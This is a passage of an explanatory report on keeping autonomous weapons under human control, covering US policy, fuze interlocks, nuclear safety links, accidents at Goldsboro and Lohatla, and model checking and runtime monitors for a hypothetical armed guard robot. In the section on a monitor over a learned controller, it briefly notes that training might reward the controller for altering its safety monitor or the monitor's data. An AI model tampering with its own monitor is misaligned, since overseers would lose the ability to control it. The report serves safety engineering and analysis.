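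President Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive, but it still seems not to have appeared by early December, three months after its deadline. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans for its new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first operational stage by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If the update is still missing then, the command will start work under a policy that the President ordered the Pentagon to replace more than a year earlier.

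In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the planned revision would prevent friendly fire, both by autonomous weapons and by weapons whose operators follow a software recommendation. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also raised the possibility that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, so that a host country would restrict American bases or flights. The adversary would need to trick the system only once to achieve that political aim.

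The memorandum requires something close to a stop control. AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can watch a system's actions and their results, and can "take corrective action as needed". A veto would satisfy that definition if the operator had time to use it. The White House also ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The order followed a dispute in February and March in which, according to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

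The order settles who may control the switch, at least on the American side. A supplier with a remote off switch could stop a weapon that its own army was misusing. It could also disarm soldiers mid-battle, as could an enemy who broke into the supplier's network. The military's concern is reasonable, but removing outside vetoes leaves more responsibility with the people in the chain of command who are supposed to watch these systems.

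This monitoring appears to be patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, out of more than 300 under development. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), so they can hardly promise that somebody will intervene. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The office that helps to teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, some were at an early stage, and not all of them are weapons.

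### The international talks

Governments discuss these weapons through a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose second protocol limits how long scattered mines stay active. A growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a ban.

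Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new wording is closer to the American position, since "judgement" can take place before launch and "context-appropriate" allows for different weapons. Keeping the word "control" suggests that somebody should also be able to affect what the weapon does after launch, but the phrase leaves open whether a person must always be able to interrupt or deactivate the weapon.

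An absolute duty to keep that ability would be violated by a homing missile that accepts no commands after launch, or a drone that finishes its attack after the link fails. Armies have used such weapons for decades, and states that own them are unlikely to agree to the duty. A duty to keep the ability "where feasible" would be easier to accept, but an enemy could then make it infeasible by jamming the link. Negotiators could instead extend the mine protocol's approach and require every weapon to deactivate itself after a set time or outside a set area unless a person renews its permission.

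Requiring only that a stop control exists would achieve little. In 2018 China publicly supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues consider technologically and logically implausible. One criterion was that nobody could stop the device once it had started. Under that definition, a manufacturer could exempt a weapon from the ban by adding a stop button, even if the operator had only two seconds to press it.

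## Physical interlocks and arming sequences

A stop button works only if somebody presses it in time, so weapons also have interlocks, devices that block an action until an independent condition holds. On the depot robot, for example, neither the operator nor the software can fire the gun until a soldier turns the key.

Engineers have worked with interlocks longest in fuzes. A fuze is the part of a bomb, shell or missile that sets off the main charge. It also has to keep that charge from exploding while soldiers store, carry, load and launch the weapon.

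### How a fuze arms

In a typical artillery shell, the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. In storage, a metal barrier separates a small, sensitive starting charge from the main charge. Two locks hold the barrier in place.
2. When the gun fires, the violent acceleration releases one lock.
3. Grooves in the barrel spin the shell, and the spin releases the other lock.
4. A delay mechanism holds the barrier back until the shell is far enough from the gun crew.
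5. The barrier moves aside. The fuze is now armed, and hitting the target will set it off.

A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but doesn't spin, so at least one lock stays closed.

MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself. A different physical condition must release each one, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens only after launch has begun. According to *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army presentation (Redington, 2024), most fuzes in the First World War had a single safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. The requirement for two independent conditions dates from the Second World War.

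The current edition is Revision F of August 2017, which *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) confirmed as still valid. Work on Revision G had started by August 2026, according to a briefing from the Army office that manages fuzes, *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026).

The delay in step 4 depends on the safe separation distance, the shortest distance at which an explosion would pose an acceptable risk to the people who launched the weapon. Suppose that distance is 150 metres. A rocket flying at 200 metres a second covers it in 0.75 seconds, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second needs 7.5 seconds. If the drone meets a headwind that halves its speed, a 7.5-second timer will arm it after only 75 metres. A slow weapon should therefore measure distance as well as time.

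Which component does the sensing also matters. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes a missile whose guidance computer signals the fuze after detecting eight seconds of launch acceleration. The quiz treats this signal as an invalid arming condition, partly because the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration directly. With this design, a fault in the guidance computer could release a lock while the missile was still on its launcher.

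### Where one in a million comes from

Redington lists the highest failure rates that the standard allows for launched munitions:

| Phase | Arms too early | Explodes too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before reaching safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits on arming loosen as the launch proceeds, presumably because a fuze may spend years in a depot but less than a second near the muzzle. If an army fires 100,000 shells, the limits allow up to 100 to arm before they reach safe separation. An armed shell still needs something to trigger it, so most of those 100 would harm nobody.

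Testing alone can't prove a rate of one in a million, because 95 percent confidence would require testing about three million fuzes without a failure. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition, instead had designers calculate the rate and verify it by test as far as practical. They calculate it with a fault tree, a diagram of the faults that could lead to an accident. If an accident requires two independent faults, their probabilities multiply. Two independent safety features that each fail once in 1,000 times therefore fail together once in a million, and 3,000 tests of each are enough to support the estimate.

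But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose 5 percent of each feature's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a bad batch of springs or corrosion in a damp store:

- Both fail from the shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- Both fail separately: (0.95 × 0.001)² = 0.9 in a million

The total is about 51 in a million, roughly fifty times the calculated figure. Testing the two features separately would not reveal the problem, because each still fails one time in 1,000.

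Adding a third feature of the same kind hardly helps if the bad springs disable it as well. Making each feature twice as reliable lowers the total to about 25 in a million, while cutting the shared failures from 5 percent to 0.5 percent lowers it to about six. A designer who can fund only one improvement should usually make the features different from each other. Revision F added a definition of common-cause failures, as Lalbahadur notes, but an engineer cannot determine from a definition whether the right figure is 5 percent or 0.5 percent.

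Redington explains that analysts may assume a complex software path will fail with certainty, provided that a hardware barrier still blocks the accident and meets the required rate alone. They then multiply a software failure probability of 1 by the barrier's one in a million, and don't have to estimate the reliability of code that nobody can fully analyse. The same method would work equally well for a robot's target-recognition software. The benefit lasts only while the barrier is closed, because once the depot's soldier has turned the key, that interlock no longer protects anyone from a software error.

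### Always and never

Nuclear weapons face the strictest version of these demands, the always/never requirement. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, only the President can give a proper order to use them.

A weapon should never fire by accident and should always fire when properly ordered to, but requiring more signals before it can fire helps with the first requirement and hurts the second. Suppose a weapon needs two separate signals, and each signal path independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a false signal and the same chance of blocking a real one. The weapon fires by accident only if both paths send false signals, which is a one-in-a-million chance. But either path can block a proper order, so the chance that the weapon fails to fire when ordered is about 2 in 1,000.

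A designer can reduce both accidental firings and failures to fire by using three independent signals and letting the weapon fire when any two are present. An accidental firing then requires two false signals, and a failure to fire requires two blocked ones. If each signal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of each error, both rates are about three in a million, because there are three possible pairs. This arrangement requires more hardware and adds another chance of a shared fault.

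Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) show that in 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", partly because setting off a weapon required four separate control mechanisms. Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, was less confident. Its 1959 engineering study described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", since a completely safe weapon would not be ready for use.

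### Goldsboro, 1961

In early 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Both were set to "safe".

Cords between the aircraft and each bomb were meant to pull out safety pins when a crew released the bomb on purpose. The break-up pulled them out instead, which started the sequence leading to detonation. The bombs then behaved differently:

- One came down by parachute and landed almost intact. Much of its arming sequence had run, but its arm/safe switch was still at "safe", which prevented a nuclear explosion.
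- The other fell without an open parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery it needed. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed", but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for the bomb to detonate.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe, as WWNO's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reports. By his count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013).

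The switch on the intact bomb worked as its designers intended, but it is hard to call the accident a success. The crash moved the same type of switch on the free-falling bomb to "armed", and the National Security Archive adds that the switch had failed in other incidents too. An unopened parachute and some broken contacts, neither of which any engineer had planned on, protected North Carolina from that bomb.

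The Joint Chiefs had counted four mechanisms as though each would fail for its own reasons. If each failed once in 100 times, independently, all four would fail together once in 100 million. If a crash disables three of them at once, only the fourth is left, and the risk in that crash is one in 100. (The rates are invented.)

In the late 1960s, after several more accidents, a policy review set a new limit of one in a million on the annual risk of an accidental detonation. The limit applied to an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons, even if accidents occurred. Officials still couldn't show that they met it. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that nobody could calculate how unsafe a weapon would be in some accidents, and they named four weapon types that needed urgent attention.

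### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers built the first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). A strong link is a rugged mechanical part that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators. It lets the energy through only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, called the unique signal.

An ordinary switch may close when it receives any voltage, which a crash can supply through a crushed cable. *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* explains that the unique signal is meant to communicate intent unambiguously, in a form that accidents are highly unlikely to imitate. Twenty pulses of two kinds can form more than a million patterns, so a random sequence has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching the right one. Damaged wiring doesn't produce truly random sequences, so an engineer would avoid regular patterns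 that a fault might generate, such as simple alternation.

Unlike the signature on a depot order, the unique signal proves only that the order was not stray electricity.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, built to fail early in an accident. In a fire, it should stop working well before the heat destroys the strong link. The weapon is then useless, which is acceptable because nobody wants to use a weapon that has just been in a fire. The two parts have to sit close together so that they heat up together. If the fire reached the strong link first, the strong link might fail before the weak link.

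Designers surround the detonation circuits with a barrier against stray electricity, and can put two sets of strong and weak links in series to reach the one-in-a-million target. Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link* notes that the two sets have very different designs, to avoid failures that would disable both. Some in the military resisted features like these, according to The President and the Bomb, a website that summarises a Sandia documentary. Their worry that the weapon might not always work when ordered was legitimate, since each added set can block a proper order.

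The depot robot could use the same two ideas. Its firing circuit could require a pattern instead of a plain voltage, and a heat-sensitive component could cut the firing power in a fire. The burning robot would still be dangerous to stand near, because heat can set off the cartridges without any current.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, could aim, fire and reload automatically, but it was in manual mode that day.

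Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel. In electric mode, the barrel can move, but only within limits that a computer enforces. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung fully to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the row.

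Early press reports described a computer out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described the gun firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentioned theories of a software fault. Even the later accounts disagree about the burst. A Mail & Guardian report, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), puts its length at an eighth of a second, which is implausible because it would mean at least 120 shots a second from one barrel.

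A military board of inquiry blamed a broken connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects its hand motor. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Lekota said that a pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*).

The board and the police also ruled out negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed in *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008). His information suggested that end-stops, which limit how far a gun can turn, were not in place. He said they would have stopped the swing and disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic power.

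These explanations are compatible, because a broken connection can explain why the gun began to swing and missing end-stops can explain why it kept going. The board's finding about the pins doesn't establish whether anyone was negligent. If ten of the 48 guns already had sheared pins before the accident, an inspection of five chosen at random would have had about a 71 percent chance of finding one. It is harder to judge whether the army had any reason to look, because it kept the full report secret. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, after a new minister took office an opposition politician was still asking why the gun's safety pins had not limited its arc.

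According to Lekota, the crew meant to fire. An interlock on the trigger would have let the gun fire, as it should on a firing range, so only an interlock on the gun's direction could have saved the soldiers to its left.

### Interlocks on a robot's gun

A bullet has no fuze to keep it harmless for the first hundred metres, so a gun's interlocks have to act before the shot. The depot robot would need at least two more besides its key:

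- The trigger signal and a separate safety signal travel by different wires, and the gun fires only if both arrive.
- Steel end-stops keep the barrel from turning towards the guardhouse, and a switch cuts the firing current if the barrel gets close to them.

The robot's software may also enforce the permitted sector, but it should read the barrel's angle from a different sensor than the one the switch uses. If both use the same sensor, a single loose part can defeat both, much as a single crash disabled several devices at Goldsboro.

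Such interlocks sometimes block a proper shot. At a demonstration in Switzerland, a Rheinmetall anti-aircraft turret that had fired in the morning failed to fire for guests in the afternoon. Fiorenza reported for the defence publisher Janes that the company blamed a defective pin in the hand controller, which affected a redundant safety signal for the trigger. On a firing range, this wrongful hold was only embarrassing, but during a drone attack the crew would have needed a spare controller within reach.

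### Calling off a munition in flight

An artillery fuze arms once and does not need to return to a safe state, but a loitering munition may need to, because its operator can call off an attack and may want to recover the aircraft.

Calling off the dive and making the warhead safe are separate actions. An operator who steers away before the point of no return spares the target but leaves an armed warhead in the air. To make the warhead safe again, the fuze has to move its barrier back into place or drain its firing energy, and then signal that it has done so.

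Ostar-Exel and Picinic describe JOTP-057, new American guidance, as criteria for "safe and recoverable" remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones. They expected NATO to ratify a matching agreement in September 2026. They class the drone guidance as optional, depending on whether it applies, while the main fuze standard is mandatory.

The older rules are hard to apply to drones. A quadcopter takes off about as gently as a lift, so a fuze that senses acceleration can't easily distinguish a launch from a soldier carrying the drone upstairs. If the fuze relied on the operator's radio command instead, signing the command would make it hard to forge, but the operator could still send it too early, with the drone on the ground beside him. At least one safety feature should therefore detect flight, for example by measuring airspeed or distance from the launch point.

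The fuze must also be safe when a drone is recovered. *MIL-STD-1316E* required firing energy to drain away within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or the end of the fuze's arming life. That may be tolerable for a dud in an empty field, but a drone can be back among its owners in five minutes. If the fuze fails to return to safe once in 1,000 times, a force that recovers 2,000 drones will on average get two back armed. Soldiers stand as close to a landing drone as to one awaiting launch, so the one-in-a-million limit would be a sensible target for both. They also need to see whether the fuze is armed before they touch the drone. Revision F already requires a visual indication on bomb fuzes that store energy internally.

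Safety boards are under pressure to approve such weapons quickly. A Pentagon memo of July 2025 promised cheap, expendable drones to every squad and gave the boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small ones. That may be enough time to check a drone that carries an already approved fuze, but it seems short for a new fuze, because reviewers have to understand in detail how it works and how it can fail.

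### Intended shots at the wrong target

Fuzes and strong links prevent unintended explosions, but they allow a weapon to fire when someone means it to. The crew that shot down the British Tornado meant to fire, so a safer fuze on the Patriot missile would not have saved the two airmen. Safer fuzes would not have prevented the strikes on the hospital at Kunduz and the school at Minab either, because those weapons were also fired intentionally.

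An interlock can still rule out some wrong targets in advance if they stay in one place. The depot robot's end-stops protect the guardhouse even when the operator is certain he sees a raider at its door. They don't protect a farmer who walks into the permitted sector, and widening the blocked area to protect him would leave part of the fence undefended.

A spring can respond to acceleration and a switch to an angle, but neither can detect that a man has dropped his rifle or that an approval is eleven seconds old. An interlock that checks conditions like these needs sensors and software to evaluate them.

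## Software that supervises the switch

When software checks the conditions for firing, a programming mistake can make the gun fire, so engineers have to show that the program is correct before anyone relies on it.

### Writing the rules exactly

The depot robot's table describes its transitions in ordinary words. To check software against it, engineers need rules that are clearly true or false at every moment. Zheng and colleagues write such rules for self-driving cars in temporal logic, a notation in which G ("globally") means that something holds at all times and the arrow means "if ... then". On the depot robot, the main rules might be:

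1. G (the gun is firing → an approval exists, it is under ten seconds old, and it is for the person the gun is tracking)
2. G (a stop command arrives → the firing current is off within 0.1 seconds)
3. G (the robot restarts → it is in a hold state and has no approvals)
4. G (the robot is in abort → it stays there until a soldier turns the key)

Rule 1 shows an ambiguity in the table, which requires the approval to be under ten seconds old when the burst starts. If a two-second burst starts 9.5 seconds after approval, the table allows it to finish, but rule 1 forbids firing during the last 1.5 seconds. Either choice could be reasonable, but without an exact rule a programmer would probably choose one without noticing.

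A robot that never fires obeys all four rules, so engineers need at least one rule against wrongful hold, such as "if the operator approves a track and every other condition is met, the gun fires within three seconds".

The people who write the rules may also leave one out. Chepuri and Srivastava's authorisation gate once accepted an improper return to base because a mission lacked one condition. A checklist helps, but it can miss some requirements. Mavridou and colleagues tested their categories of human-robot requirements on 448 new requirements from 19 sources, and 36 fitted none of the categories, though some of those may have had little to do with teamwork.

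### Searching every reachable state

Model checking is an automatic search for a way to break a rule. Engineers first describe the robot as a small set of variables:

| Variable | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| State | Safe, armed, standby, ready, authorised, firing, abort | 7 |
| Person the gun is tracking | Nobody, the raider, the guard | 3 |
| Person the operator approved | Nobody, the raider, the guard | 3 |
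| Approval's age on the robot's timer | 0 to 9 seconds, or more | 11 |
| Approval's true age | 0 to 9 seconds, or more | 11 |
| Radio link | Working, lost | 2 |
| Power | On, off | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 30,492 combinations. The program starts with the robot in "safe" and lists every combination that a single event, such as a turned key or a power cut, could lead to. It checks each one against the rules, then lists the combinations that could follow from each new one, and repeats this until it finds a violation or has nothing new to check. If it finds a violation, it prints the events that led to it.

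Suppose the designers want the robot to survive a brief power cut, so they make it save its state and its approval in permanent memory. The timer and the tracking software start afresh. The search would find this path:

1. The robot tracks a raider, the first person it has seen that night, and labels him track 1.
2. The operator approves track 1.
3. The power fails before the aim settles, and the raider runs away.
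4. A minute later the power returns. The robot reloads "authorised" and the approval for track 1, and its timer reads zero.
5. The tracking software sees a guard and labels him track 1.
6. The aim settles. The robot finds a fresh approval for track 1 and shoots the guard.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If the operator approves three shots in an eight-hour watch, an approval is in force for at most 30 of the watch's 28,800 seconds. A tester who cuts the power at a random moment has about one chance in a thousand of doing so while an approval is in force.

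The search finds the fault only because rule 1 concerns the real person and the real time. If engineers had written the rule in terms of the robot's own records, the shot at the guard would have satisfied it, because the stored track number matched and the timer showed less than ten seconds. The model therefore has two ages for the approval, even though the robot can read only one.

Deleting all approvals at restart removes this path. If a new search finds no violation, the engineers have proved that the model satisfies its rules, but the code may still differ from the model. A model of Patriot that counted time in exact tenths of a second would have passed, because the error that disabled the battery at Dhahran arose when the code converted the count.

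The model's size is the other difficulty. Adding ten yes/no variables raises the number of combinations to about 31 million, which a computer that checks a million a second can search in half a minute. Adding 30 instead raises it to about 33 trillion, which would take the same computer more than a year. Engineers have methods for searching large models faster, but they usually also leave details out, and an omitted detail may cause an accident.

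Model checking can also show whether a limit is built into the machine or exists only in the operators' instructions. According to Tan, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used semi-autonomously only because of doctrine and policy. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. If only a written procedure keeps a drone out of its autonomous mode, the model checker's search will reach that mode, unless the designers have removed the transition to it from the software.

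### A monitor over a learned controller

Exhaustive search suits a state table, but not an aiming program that is a neural network with millions of numbers learned from examples. Engineers can leave such a program unverified and use a small, verified program to supervise it. They call this runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. It has a complex main controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the machine is about to cross a limit.

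In Zheng and colleagues' version, the supervisor receives the machine's state, its current mode and the main controller's proposed command, then either passes that command on or replaces it. Its task is to keep the machine inside a "control-invariant set". From every state in that set, at least one available command leads to another state in the set, so the supervisor always has a safe command available.

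Suppose the depot's guardhouse stands just outside the edge of the permitted sector. The gun mount can turn at up to 60 degrees a second, its brake can slow it by 120 degrees a second every second, and the monitor takes 0.05 seconds to react. The room it needs to stop is

speed × 0.05 + speed² / (2 × 120)

| Turning speed (degrees a second) | Room needed to stop (degrees) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
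| 30 | 5.3 |
| 60 | 18 |

The invariant set contains every combination of angle and speed that leaves at least this much room. A monitor that did not account for speed would have to keep the barrel 18 degrees from the edge at all times, which would leave part of the fence undefended.

The backup must also be fail-safe in the survey's sense, meaning it must safely reach a lasting minimal risk condition in a finite number of steps. From full speed, the mount stops in 0.55 seconds, or 55 steps if the monitor runs a hundred times a second. If the backup cuts the firing current before braking, the gun can't fire while the mount slows, and it stays blocked after the mount stops. A diving munition may have no safe way to reach such a condition, so the monitor would have to act before the dive.

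A monitor this simple may need only a few hundred lines of code, which engineers can check thoroughly. They can then retrain or replace the aiming software without repeating the proof, provided that the brake, the sensors and the monitor stay the same. This is a strong argument for the design, but it holds only if the main controller can't alter the monitor or the data the monitor receives. Training might reward a learning controller for altering either one.

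The monitor acts once the danger is known. Zheng and colleagues call this reactive safety and contrast it with proactive safety, which keeps several responses open while the situation is unclear. For example, a car approaching another that might turn across its path can follow a course that suits either outcome until it has to commit.

The depot robot could do something similar by keeping its camera on an unidentified person and its barrel ten degrees to one side. If he turned out to be a raider, the gun would need about 0.6 seconds to swing onto him and stop. If he turned out to be a guard, an accidental burst in the meantime would probably have missed him. Zheng and colleagues recommend planning for both outcomes, even when one is unlikely, until the evidence passes a threshold such as 95 percent. After that, any guarantee depends on the person having been identified correctly.

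### Unsafe ways to fire and to hold

Engineers also need a way to discover which rules to write. They can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method, to look for ways that commands passing between people and machines could lead to accidents. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They stress that a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, a danger that older methods of looking for broken parts may miss.

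Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe if someone gave it, withheld it, gave it at the wrong moment, or kept it in force for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for causes. For the depot robot, the third step might produce this:

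| | "Fire" is unsafe when | "Hold" is unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The figure at the fence is a returning guard | Raiders are shooting at the guardhouse |
| Withheld | Raiders are cutting through the fence | A child has run behind the target |
| Too early | Someone is still in the line of fire | The guards it is covering haven't reached the wall |
| Too late | The man has dropped his rifle | The bullets have left the barrel |
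| Too long | The burst goes on after the target has fallen | The danger to the child has passed and raiders arrive |
| Too short | The burst ends while the raider can still shoot | The gun becomes live while guards are still outside |

The last cell shows a gap in the handling of unsigned stop commands. After such a command, the robot holds fire for 30 seconds while the operator decides whether to extend the hold, but no rule covers what happens if he does nothing. The robot could return to "ready" with every earlier approval cancelled. It would still hold fire in that state, so a guard outside the fence would stay safe unless somebody approved a new shot. This rule would also prevent an enemy from disarming the gun for the whole night with one forged message.

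Engineers can turn each cell of the table into a rule and give it to the model checker. The method doesn't estimate how likely these failures are, and the table will contain only dangers the team thought of. Barrett and colleagues also limit their work to a simple control loop and leave out systems, like the depot robot, in which a human and an AI share control.

### What a proof says about the target

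Rule 1 requires the gun to fire at the person the operator approved, but it doesn't require that person to be a raider. Engineers could add the rule G (the gun is firing → the target is hostile), but the robot has no sensor for hostility. It has only the software's label and the operator's judgement.

If the model allows both the software and the operator to be wrong, the search will quickly find a path in which the software mislabels a guard, the operator agrees and the gun fires. The only change to the switching logic that can remove that path is to stop the robot from ever firing. If the model assumes that labels are always right, the search will prove the rule, but the proof won't apply to a real fence at night, where labels can be wrong.

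Zheng and colleagues found the same divide in research on self-driving cars. Engineers typically manage physical hazards with formal guarantees, but rely heavily on experiments for unfamiliar objects and errors about what something means. For a weapon, a proof can cover the timer, the approval and the barrel angle, but engineers depend on tests for target identification.

### Three million trials

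Suppose a weapon fires wrongly in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a single wrongful shot is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial a minute, day and night |
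|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 5.7 years |

If the weapon fails once during the trials, the last figure rises to about 4.7 million.

If 20 people a night come within view of each depot robot, and the robots wrongly shoot one in a million, an army with a thousand of them can expect a wrongful shot every 50 nights. A single robot would wrongly shoot someone about once in 137 years, so a limit of one in a million may seem stricter than necessary when only one robot is considered.

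A thousand simulators could complete three million trials in about two days. But the formula assumes that the trials resemble the situations the weapon will meet, in the right proportions. If the trials never include a guard in a borrowed coat, they provide no evidence of how the software would respond to one. Running one scene three million times also provides little more evidence than running it once, because software usually responds the same way to exactly the same input.

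*MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's main system-safety standard, says that engineers can't estimate software reliability the way they estimate hardware reliability, according to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools.

### Updates and combined systems

Test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers update the depot robot's recognition software every 30 days and restart the count each time, one trial a minute gives them 43,200 trials per version. Even with no failures, that supports only a claim that the software fails less than about once in 14,400 trials. They can reuse some earlier results if they can show that the update didn't affect those results, but this is hard with a neural network because retraining may change its answer to any image.

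Combining systems causes a similar problem. Two depot robots have up to 930 million joint combinations of the model's variables, and they may fail in ways that neither would alone. Suppose the first robot passes its approval for track 17 to the second, whose own track 17 is a guard. The approval matches the track number on both robots, yet the second one shoots the wrong man. Tan expects individual weapons to become parts of a larger network of intelligent platforms, and warns that this could strain policies written for single weapon systems. The military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, does list a hazard analysis for systems of systems among the tasks that its latest revision added.

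### What American rules require

Under the Pentagon's safety standard, engineers place each piece of software in one of five categories, according to how much control it has over a hazard, and rate the severity of the possible accident on a four-step scale. The category and the severity rating together determine the "level of rigor", the minimum set of checks for that software. If a team doesn't complete those checks, it has to assign the hazard a risk level from a fixed table, according to a briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

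The highest control category is "autonomous", used here in a third official sense to mean software that controls dangerous hardware when nothing else can intervene in time. The depot robot's fire-control program might belong in this category even under control by consent, because there may be no independent check between the operator's approval and the burst. Manufacturers have a practical reason to add a separate monitor, since it could move the program into a less demanding category.

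The most demanding level includes analysing the code itself. This is useful for a state table but reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on learned numbers. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), slides from a Pentagon information centre, concludes that current safety requirements are probably unsuited to systems that use AI.

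A technical group also identified 62 gaps in the standard in 2024, according to another NDIA briefing, and the Air Force was to prepare a new revision if officials approved it. No revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk, and proposes using the car industry's safety standard to help.

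The Department of Defense's directive also requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests have to include adversaries who adapt and look for unanticipated "emergent behavior". After the first operational tests, any further change requires checks that critical safety features still work, using automated tools wherever feasible. Senior officials can ask for a waiver of the special review of autonomous weapons when the military need is urgent, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing requirements.

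The directive makes one official responsible for developing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets no maximum failure rate itself. The same official is responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. The depot robot's state table is one of those parts, so a tester could insist on rules like the four above. Another office handles guidance on testing the AI.

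The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming is sensible after an accident, but each correction weakens the evidence from earlier tests. A small verified monitor reduces this problem because engineers can often correct the main controller without changing the monitor.

AI may write some of these corrections. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), took effect on September 8. It treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This is a reasonable minimum, but a human reviewer could easily miss the restart fault, because each program looks correct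 by itself. Requiring developers to rerun the model checker as well would catch it more reliably. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction also links operational evaluation to the automated systems that build and deliver new software, which would be a natural place to run such a check.

Evidence about how armed robots perform under these rules is scarce. Chepuri and Srivastava had not yet run their authorisation gate on a robot. The radio station KJZZ reported that six of the ten Pentagon officials GAO surveyed about military AI projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Some of those systems identify targets automatically. The officials' answers suggest the teams were looking for problems, but don't show how often the systems fail.

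Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to shorten its safety reviews. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons, which are similar to the depot robot. He told the armed services not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay, and allowed interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. The Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the wording may have changed.

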